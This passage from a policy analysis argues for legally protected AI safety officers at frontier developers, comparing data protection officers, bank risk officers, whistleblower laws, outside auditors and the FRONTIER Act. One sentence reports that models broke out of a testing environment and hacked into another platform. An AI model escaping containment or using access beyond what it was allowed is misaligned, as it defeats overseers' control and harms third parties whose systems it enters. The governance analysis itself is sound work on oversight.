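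On paper, this looks rather like a bank's structure. The internal team checks other people's work and has access to directors who are supposed to be independent of the chief executive. The Accord also gives the board committee a duty to see that problems get fixed, which is more than the GDPR's articles on DPOs require of top management.

The Accord defines almost none of its important terms. The companies promise to "empower" the internal team, which could mean letting it stop a training run or only letting it raise concerns. The clauses on the team don't require it to be separate from research or limit the companies' power to close it, cut its budget or dismiss its head. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test the controls, and that it leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings.

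The board committee also needs to be independent of whoever controls the company. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy order gave Meta's privacy committee safeguards against Mark Zuckerberg's voting power, but the Accord's clause on board committees calls only for an independent committee.

Independent directors can also give way to pressure from outside the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. President Trump lobbied the directors, who reinstated Huang 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The dispute was not about the safety of AI models, but it involved two signatories of the Accord, Nvidia and Trump.

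The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. The commission has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. It would have an argument against a company that publicly claimed to have an empowered safety team after closing that team. The argument would be much weaker if the team still existed but had no influence.

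### Will Congress turn it into law?

The Accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The administration has not hurried to do so. In October 2026 it set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Baker Botts, part of its job is to consider how *existing* liability laws could apply to AI companies.

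Congress may be keener on binding safety rules, since Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and many lawmakers from both parties want such rules. But the president can veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. At the start of December, the main proposals were still pending bills, drafts or outlines. Three members of the House had announced one of the outlines only weeks earlier, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

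Most of the proposals rely more on outsiders than on company officers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that combines whistleblower protection with regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework is an exception and would require an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

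A legislator who has just read about AI agents breaking into another company's systems understandably wants someone outside the company who can intervene, even if that person depends on the company for information.

### What do the companies' own policies contain?

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI looked for these roles in the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a criterion, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One or more researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all of it for consistency.

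The median score across the twelve frameworks for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for something similar, and the other eight scored 0%. Microsoft, for example, has a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", but its framework does not clearly define the officer's duties. The median was also 0% for having a central department that coordinates the management of AI risks. Seven of the frameworks did not mention internal audit.

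All six companies that later signed the Accord were in the study:

| | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

To keep their promise of an independent board committee, most of the Accord's signatories will have to create one or at least start writing about it.

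The second possibility is real, because the study scored documents, not companies. Meta, like other big technology companies, has an internal audit department, but its safety framework doesn't give that department a role. A company might also have a powerful safety executive it never mentions publicly, or describe one in detail but ignore her in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

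Still, silence in these documents is informative. A safety framework is where a company tells regulators and the public how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. If there were an executive with the standing to say no, one would expect her to appear in it. And the roles are clearly possible, since a company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every governance criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%. On most technical criteria the best practice was much further from the ideal, which suggests that governance is held back less by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of will. (It may also just be easier to write about committees than to prove that a model is safe.)

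### Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's committees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest thing to a chief risk officer that the study found. Under the May 2025 version of the company's safety policy, the officer approved decisions to train or release certain models and made sure the policy had enough resources. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The company promised a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to board members, and protection from retaliation for anyone who made a report.

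Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them. The officer's power to approve a launch suggests the first. A safety officer who approves a model that then causes harm may want to defend it, just as a chief risk officer might defend a loan she had approved. But a company that needs the officer's signature can't easily leave her out of meetings about the launch.

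In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is likely to have more standing with the chief executive than an outside hire, and less reason to fear for his job. But a chief science officer who runs research could not be the monitoring executive the EU's Code describes, so Anthropic would have to give that responsibility to someone else or do without the presumption.

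Anthropic can rewrite the policy that the officer's position rests on, whereas a DPO's employer can't revise the GDPR. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. The Trust also receives the company's reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026.

OpenAI relies on committees, and its framework sets up a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities, judges how much risk remains after safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the decision and may do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the leaders and review their decisions, which the board can reverse. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for both the advisory group and the board committee, but only 50% for the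 ability to challenge management.

A board that can reverse a launch decision has a power that no DPO has, and that a CRO has only if her bank grants her a veto. But the board has to learn about the problem first. OpenAI's framework scored zero for both an executive risk officer and internal audit, the two functions that a bank's directors would normally rely on for bad news the chief executive didn't want them to hear.

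## What would a law creating AI safety officers contain?

Lawmakers and companies have proposed several versions of an AI safety officer, but nearly all describe her duties without limiting the company's power to fire her. A law that protected her could borrow most of its wording from the rules for data protection officers (DPOs) and bank chief risk officers (CROs). It would also have to settle some questions that are harder at an AI company, such as how much computing power she gets and whether she may delay a release.

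### Proposals that only name an officer

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require each large developer to publish a safety framework that names a "primarily responsible corporate officer". The officer would be responsible for both carrying out the framework and complying with it, so she would be checking her own work. The proposal would not limit the company's power to instruct or replace her. Like other employees, she would have a way to raise concerns, and the company would have to describe how it protects people who do so from retaliation. A company that named no officer would have 30 days to name one before it faced a penalty.

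According to the legislative database LegiPlex, one draft of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify its compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Someone who could be prosecuted over a certificate will ask questions before signing it. But a chief technology officer usually runs the work that the certificate covers, and the company could replace one who refused to sign. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

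Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, wanted an officer in far more companies. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which he introduced in November 2023, would have obliged ministers to require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an "AI officer". The officer would have had to *ensure* that the business used AI safely, ethically and without discrimination. The bill did not mention the officer's independence, resources, access to the board or dismissal. Ministers could have added such rules by regulation, and could also have created offences and fines.

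An officer under the Holmes bill could take the blame for a decision that she had opposed and had no power to stop. This is a serious objection to the bill, but a law could avoid it by giving the officer duties that match her powers. The GDPR does this for data protection officers, who advise and monitor while the company remains responsible for obeying the law.

The Holmes bill was unlikely to pass, since fewer than one in 20 bills without government backing usually succeed, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The first version lapsed when Parliament dissolved before the 2024 election, according to another law firm, Kennedys. Holmes reintroduced the same text in March 2025, as Whittaker notes in *AI Regulations for the UK?* In a June 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, Holmes was still asking for "AI responsible officers across business". The government had not announced an AI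 bill.

The American proposals of 2026 mostly omit a safety officer. The safety framework rules in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to describe their "internal governance practices", much as California's SB 53 does, but would let each company choose those practices. Baker Botts' summary of the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October covers outside evaluators and whistleblowers but does not mention the responsible officer from the company's earlier proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence aims to deter executives rather than protect an officer, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

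No proposal from 2026 appears to limit a company's power to dismiss its AI safety officer, though several exist only as outlines or private drafts and may yet include such a limit. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework comes closest, as it calls for an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes internal auditors who would report to the board of directors, not to the executives they audit. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust the risk officer's figures.

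At an AI company, the auditors would check the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release. The people who run these tests during training are often also building the model, and they want to finish it. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all promised in their safety frameworks to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. He pointed out that a pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved had a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards were good enough. An auditor could sit in on the meeting where staff assess the safeguards, interview them afterwards, and tell the board if they had reached their conclusion before looking at the evidence.

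Schuett thinks companies should not be left to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and that regulation may eventually have to require it. He concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, and recommends using outside auditors as well. His proposal protects the head of audit through her reporting line but has no rule on dismissing her.

There is limited evidence that internal audit works. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But auditors tend to choose the riskiest units, where risk has the most room to fall, and managers of audited units may want to believe the audit helped.

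*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as alarms meant to detect someone copying the model), or the committees that decide what to release. Tests of the model are the most direct, but they go out of date fastest. Reviews of committees are cheap and stay valid longest, but an auditor can approve a well-run committee that doesn't know what is happening in the company. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but had left a known software flaw unpatched.

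Critics of compliance posts worry that paperwork will replace judgement. The best way to address this is to have the officer run tests. For example, instead of just reading the company's policy on model theft, she could hire security testers to try to steal a model and see who notices.

The timing of audits is harder to fix. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model's safeguards could be three releases behind. A quicker, less thorough review still takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases.

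The proposals differ in how much they would protect the person in the post:

| Proposal | What it would create | Protection for the holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | An officer named in the company's safety framework | Only what all employees get |
| SB 1047, one draft | A senior signatory for a yearly certificate | None specific to the signatory |
| Holmes bill | An AI officer in every business that uses AI | None |
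| Jayapal's framework | A chief safety officer who reports to the board | Independence, with no known rule on removal |
| Schuett, 2023 | A head of internal audit who reports to the board | Independence from senior managers, with no rule on removal |

### Two model clauses

A clause modelled on the GDPR's rules for DPOs would protect the officer's work. For a frontier developer, it might read:

1. The developer must appoint a safety officer, chosen for her knowledge of how AI models can cause serious harm. She may be an employee or a contractor.
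2. The developer must involve her in good time whenever it decides to train, use or release a model that could cause such harm.
3. She advises the developer and monitors whether it follows the law and its own safety framework. She may consult the regulator on any matter.
4. Nobody may instruct her on how to do these tasks, and the developer may not dismiss or penalise her for doing them.
5. She reports to the highest level of management. The developer must give her the staff, computing power and access to models that she needs.
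6. She may not hold another job in which she decides how the developer trains or releases models.

This would protect a safety officer who writes a memo complaining that the company's tests were badly designed, which SB 53 may not cover. She would not have to show a danger to the public or a breach of the law, because judging the tests is one of her tasks. But the company could still claim to have dismissed her for another reason. A legislature could close that gap by adding the German rule: "The developer may remove her from the post, or end her employment, only for just cause. Her employment keeps this protection for a year after she leaves the post."

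A clause modelled on the rules for bank CROs would give her more standing and leave her dismissal to the directors:

1. The developer must have a chief safety officer, a senior executive whose department is separate from research and products.
2. She measures the developer's risks and compares them with limits that the board has approved.
3. She may speak to the board's risk committee at any time without other executives present. She must tell the committee when she disagrees significantly with the chief executive about a risk.
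4. The developer may not appoint her, remove her or set her pay without the committee's approval.
5. Her pay may not depend on sales or release dates.
6. If she leaves the post for any reason, the developer must tell the regulator why.

The data protection officer (DPO) clause makes an officer hard to punish, but her employer can ignore her fairly easily. The chief risk officer (CRO) clause requires the directors to listen to her, though they can still fire her. Evidence from banks suggests that access to an active board matters more than a title, so the CRO clause is probably the better base for a law on AI safety officers. A legislature could then add the DPO clause's bans on telling the officer how to do her job and on penalizing her for doing it.

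### Which companies, and who would do the job?

The Holmes bill would have covered even a hairdresser with a chatbot that takes bookings. In the 2026 Lords debate, one member objected that more red tape would favour established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over "scrappy upstarts". That is a good argument against requiring every company to have an officer, but a much weaker one against a law that covers only companies spending billions.

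The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large if it trained a model above a computing threshold and, over the previous three years, both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover a developer of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research costs above $1 billion. A laboratory with rich backers and no products could spend $2 billion a year and fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition because it has no revenue. Spending is the better test for requiring a safety officer, since a model can be dangerous before anyone has paid to use it.

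A narrow law would also need fewer qualified people. An opponent of an Illinois bill requiring outside audits of frontier developers complained that it "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026). Schuett agrees that few candidates know both AI and auditing, and suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. But a law covering about as many companies as the EU's Code, which its drafters expected to apply to five to 15, would need no more than 15 officers at first.

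Those officers would need staff, who are in short supply. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a permanent head inside the company who brings in outside specialists, with a mix that the company could change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Companies in Europe similarly rushed to hire DPOs before the GDPR took effect, when newspapers wrote about a "talent war", according to Ropes & Gray. They filled the posts, but often with people who had little time for the job.

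### Who approves her removal if the founder controls the board?

The chief risk officer clause depends on the risk committee, and a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who refuse him. The Facebook order deals with this by letting other independent directors choose the committee's members and by making those members hard to remove. A statute could copy that and also bar the removal of a committee member while a vote on the officer is pending. Anthropic already has part of such a system, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors.

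Directors can have formal power over a chief executive and still lose a dispute with him. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. He returned after an outcry inside and outside the company, and some of the directors had to resign. A committee that remembered this would think hard before telling a popular chief executive that he could not dismiss his safety officer.

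Allowing dismissal only for just cause would keep the founder from controlling the decision, because a court would settle disputes and the founder does not appoint the judges. This would be a bigger change in the United States than in Germany, since most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. But it would cost an AI company much less, relative to its budget, than it would cost a furniture retailer. If a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research had to keep an unwanted officer on $3 million a year, the salary would equal 0.3% of its research budget.

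The main drawback is how long a court can take to rule. The Leistritz case took four years, in which time the industry would release about 13 major models at a rate of one every 110 days. The officer should therefore stay in the post until the court rules, unless the regulator agrees to suspend her. The company should also have to name a deputy in advance, so that a suspension doesn't leave the post empty, as the chief risk officer's post was at Silicon Valley Bank.

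### May she delay a release?

A veto would be the simplest way to make people listen to an AI safety officer. But it would also give the chief executive a strong reason to appoint someone who would never use it. And the officer might end up defending models she had let through, just as a bank's chief risk officer who approves loans might end up defending those loans.

A temporary hold would be a reasonable compromise. The officer could stop a release for up to 14 days, during which the board's risk committee would have to hear both sides, decide, and record its reasons. Fourteen days is about an eighth of the usual gap between major releases, so a hold would inconvenience the company but not ruin it. To discourage routine use, the law could allow the officer two holds a year and require the committee's consent for any more.

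Schuett accepts that internal checks cause delays, and thinks a thorough audit of GPT-4 might have held up its release by further weeks or months. He replies that rushing can cost more: after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, the market value of Google's parent company fell by $100 billion. The example supports his point less well than it seems to, because investors react quickly to public embarrassment but may not react at all to a model that makes it slightly easier to build a biological weapon. A company therefore can't rely on its share price to judge when to delay a release.

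Another objection is that other staff will leave safety to the officer. A researcher who sees a strange test result, for example, might assume that the safety officer is dealing with it. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggested that something similar happened at banks that appointed chief risk officers. When clients ask who should be responsible for AI in their organisation, Ropes & Gray answer that "it shouldn't be one individual", and that the technology, product, legal and other teams should all take part.

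The hold helps with this because the officer can object to a release but never approves one. The head of research would have to sign a statement that the model meets the company's standards, and could not later defend himself by saying the officer had approved the release.

The hold should also cover models that the company uses only internally. According to Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. An officer who could delay only public releases would have had no power to stop that test.

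### What may she see and test?

A DPO can do much of her job by reading documents and asking questions. An AI safety officer also has to run experiments on unreleased models, which creates a security risk because anyone with access could leak a model or have their credentials stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long that access lasts, and having them examine the most sensitive material only in a secure environment.

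The security risk is a good reason to have an officer inside the company. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and mostly did not inspect the sensitive evidence. An outsider may have to accept that, but a company has less excuse for refusing access to its own officer, who already works under the same security controls as other employees.

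The officer also needs computing power. Because every team wants more of it, a law that promises her only "what she needs for her tasks" would be too vague. Even OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team left room for argument. A law could instead require the developer to give her a fixed share, say 2%, of the computing power it uses for training and testing, measured every quarter, and let her decide how to use it. Companies would rightly complain that any fixed percentage is arbitrary, but they could tell whether they had complied.

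California may try a version of this. State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount, and have someone independent verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Without verification, a company could relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. But a percentage for safety research in general would not guarantee the officer any of it, because the company could spend the whole amount on projects chosen by its head of research.

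### May she own shares?

AI companies often pay senior staff partly in shares, which can make an officer reluctant to object. If she owns $20 million in shares and a month's delay would lower the price by 2%, the delay would cost her $400,000. If the delay removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, it saves her only $20,000 on average. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on the public, and the value of her shares doesn't reflect that harm. The conflict is strongest just before a company first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in October 2026.

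Shares also let the company put pressure on a safety officer after she leaves. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

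The simplest rule would be to pay the safety officer in cash rather than shares. She might then earn much less than her colleagues if the company did well, which would make it harder to recruit someone good. A less strict rule would let her receive shares on a fixed schedule, forbid the company to cancel them except for proven serious misconduct, and make her wait two years after leaving before selling them. The wait would give her less reason to care about next month's share price, though she would still lose money if her objections did lasting damage to the business.

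### What must the company tell the regulator?

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

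If she had held the protected post, the dispute would have gone differently under each model clause. Under the basic DPO clause, she would have had to show that her objections were the real reason for her dismissal. With the German addition, the company would have had to prove the discrimination to a court, and could have dismissed her if it succeeded. Under the CRO clause, the risk committee would have had to approve the dismissal, and the regulator would have received the company's explanation.

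A company that removes its safety officer should quickly explain the removal to the regulator. It could meet the same 72-hour deadline that Anthropic's draft bill gives outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce. The company should also have to explain resignations, because it can offer an officer a generous payment to leave. No settlement should stop the officer from giving the regulator her own account.

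A notice does little if the regulator only files it, so the law should also require the regulator to interview the departing officer within, say, two weeks and ask which releases she had objected to. If one of those models has not been released yet, the regulator would then know which tests to ask for.

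## Could whistleblower laws or outside auditors do the job instead?

Congress has shown more interest in whistleblowers and outside auditors than in safety officers. Either kind of law would cover part of a protected officer's job. A whistleblower law would protect employees who report dangers, and an audit law would bring in outsiders to look for dangers.

### What a whistleblower law does

A whistleblower law works mostly through lawsuits. An engineer who is fired for reporting a danger can sue, and if she wins, she gets money and perhaps her job back. The law protects people who speak up, so it has little effect on a company that employs nobody to look for dangers.

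In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that whistleblower laws use the same burden of proof as California's SB 53 and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. That presumption could have helped the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that her firing was retaliation. If her objections had counted as protected reports, the presumption would have required OpenAI to prove its own explanation for firing her.

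Compensation is harder to get right at AI companies because much of the pay is in shares. According to self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in shares. An award that covered only salary would leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Courts would probably count the shares, but Ganz and Koch want this written into the law because an employee who is unsure may keep quiet. They also want foreign employees to get temporary permission to stay in the United States, because those who lose their jobs can also lose their visas and may have to leave before a court hears the case.

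Their proposal for early court orders comes closest to the protection that a German data protection officer (DPO) has. A judge who saw reasonable cause to believe that the company had retaliated against an employee could order it to reinstate her before trial, and an appeal would not suspend the order. But the order would only restore that employee to her job, and the company would not have to replace her if she left.

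Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections extremely effective. According to a 2018 law article they cite, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. That is a good reason to protect employees, though the figures don't show how many of the whistleblowers would have kept quiet without legal protection. Fraud is also easier to report than a dangerous model. Someone who fakes invoices knows it, and a colleague may notice. But a model's dangerous ability may be unknown to everyone in the company until someone runs the right test, which whistleblower laws don't require anyone to do.

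### The people whose job is to warn

Whistleblower laws can be weakest for the employees most likely to find a danger. Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not consistently protect "duty speech", the legal term for what someone says as part of her job.

For example, a safety researcher might find that a model gives good advice on making a virus more contagious, and tell her manager. If the company then fires her, it can argue that her report wasn't whistleblowing because making such reports is her job. It could not use this argument against an accountant who came across the same result by accident and reported it.

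The GDPR does the opposite and protects a DPO from being punished for performing her tasks. SB 53 expressly covers employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks, so the argument that reports made as part of the job are unprotected should be weaker in California. Ganz and Koch recommend that every whistleblower law protect such reports without extra scrutiny.

Many whistleblower laws also don't cover reports of dangers that are legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks in question weren't illegal yet. Only a few states also protect reports of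 a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would close much of the second gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover current and former employees of AI companies, as well as independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

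Employees could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law in developing or using AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI poses to the public. The last category matters most for safety staff, because the danger need not be illegal. An employee would have to reasonably believe she was reporting one of these things, but would not have to be right.

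An employee who reported a danger would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud. At best, then, she would end up about where she started, after suing one of the richest companies in the world.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

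### The FRONTIER Act

The main audit bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
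| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Retain a licensed verification organisation |

The auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework.

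This is the closest the bill comes to a safety officer. If nobody held such a post, the auditor could point that out, and the company would have to publish a summary of the audit. But the bill itself neither requires the company to create the post nor limits its power to dismiss whoever holds it. The Commerce Department could perhaps add a post by regulation, since it would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including their internal governance practices. An auditor would also have to decide how much power makes a person "empowered", as X's auditors had to decide how much authority was "sufficient".

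The licensed verifier has a harder task because it judges whether the framework is good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier can ask for unredacted documents and speak to staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the wording first.

If the verifier determines that a model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the verifier reaches that conclusion, which may be weeks after somebody in the company first saw the evidence. The verifier cannot stop anything itself, but the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days on a full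 one. A company that defies the order faces fines of up to $10 million a day.

A verifier has one strong reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had pointed out the problem and the company failed to fix it. But the company chooses its verifier, and the bill does not limit the company's power to switch to another. X changed auditors after a relatively critical report. The department might deal with this in its rules on conflicts of interest, which don't exist yet.

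The bill doesn't protect employees either, although the broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June did, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. An employee could report a serious incident through the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public, but the bill wouldn't stop her company from firing her for it. The department could also ignore her report, although it would have to review every report from a developer.

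The bill might weaken the state laws that do protect her. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws this clause targets. SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't clearly fall under any of these areas, but a company that had fired someone would have an incentive to argue that it does.

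That clause may not survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

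An auditor who visits once a year misses most of what happens. To address this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, in which they promised checks by an outside auditor or evaluator.

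An embedded evaluator could hear about a problem the same day the staff do, and she would not depend on the company for promotion. But if her access rests on a voluntary pledge, the company could end it or slowly narrow it, as companies have done with their own safety teams. She might also come to like the people she evaluates, a problem Arndorfer and Minto found among risk staff at banks.

### One release, three routes

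Suppose a very large developer in San Francisco plans to release a model next Wednesday. This Wednesday, its safety lead discovers that the company tested the safeguards only on an earlier version. She tries 40 requests for help attacking a hospital's computer network, and the final version answers six of them. She wants two more weeks of tests. The chief executive thinks six is tolerable and a rival will release first if they wait.

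The table compares what she could do as a protected officer, what she could do as a whistleblower, and what a verifier could do under the FRONTIER Act. It assumes the officer can delay a release for 14 days, a power no current law gives her.

| | Protected officer | Whistleblower | Outside verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows about the six answers | This Wednesday | This Wednesday | When it asks or someone tells it |
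| Can act | The same day | The same day | After it has judged the evidence |
| Can stop | The release, for 14 days | Nothing | Nothing, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model |

As a protected officer, she delays the release that afternoon. She uses her guaranteed computing power to try 4,000 requests instead of 40, and takes the results to the board's risk committee, which decides. If the committee sides with the chief executive, the model comes out at most two weeks late. Under a law modelled only on the GDPR, she would have no power to delay the release. She could object and call the regulator, but the chief executive could still release the model on time.

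As a whistleblower, she has the same information but can only pass it on. If she reports the problem inside the company, SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors could all come after the release. Regulators may be no faster. The EU's whistleblowing directive, which Ganz and Koch treat as a model, gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond in substance. Even an authority that met the first deadline might not acknowledge her report until the day of the release.

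She also has to decide whether the law covers her. SB 53 counts a risk as *catastrophic* only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Six bad answers about a hospital might meet that standard. If she guesses wrong, she may have risked her job without legal protection.

The verifier knows less than the officer does. It is entitled to see the test results, but it has no reason to ask for them this week unless someone calls. If she calls on Wednesday and the verifier needs until Monday to repeat the tests and conclude that a catastrophe is imminent, the bill gives it until Thursday, the day after the release, to tell the Secretary. A conscientious verifier would tell him at once, and he could then suspend the model before anyone outside had used it. He could also suspend it after the release, when the officer's power to delay would no longer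 help.

The verifier may instead conclude that the safeguards are poor but no catastrophe is imminent. If this overturns its last favourable report, it has seven days to send a new one, and the company then has seven days to reply. The release goes ahead in the meantime. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes outside verification and welcomed the bill, raised the same problem. It wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

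She could also lose her job for calling the verifier. SB 53 does not cover reports to a private verifier. The FRONTIER Act gives the verifier a right to speak to staff but does not protect staff who answer. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting anyone who assists a lawful investigation, which would help if the law treated the verifier's work as a lawful investigation.

### Do outside checks make the officer unnecessary?

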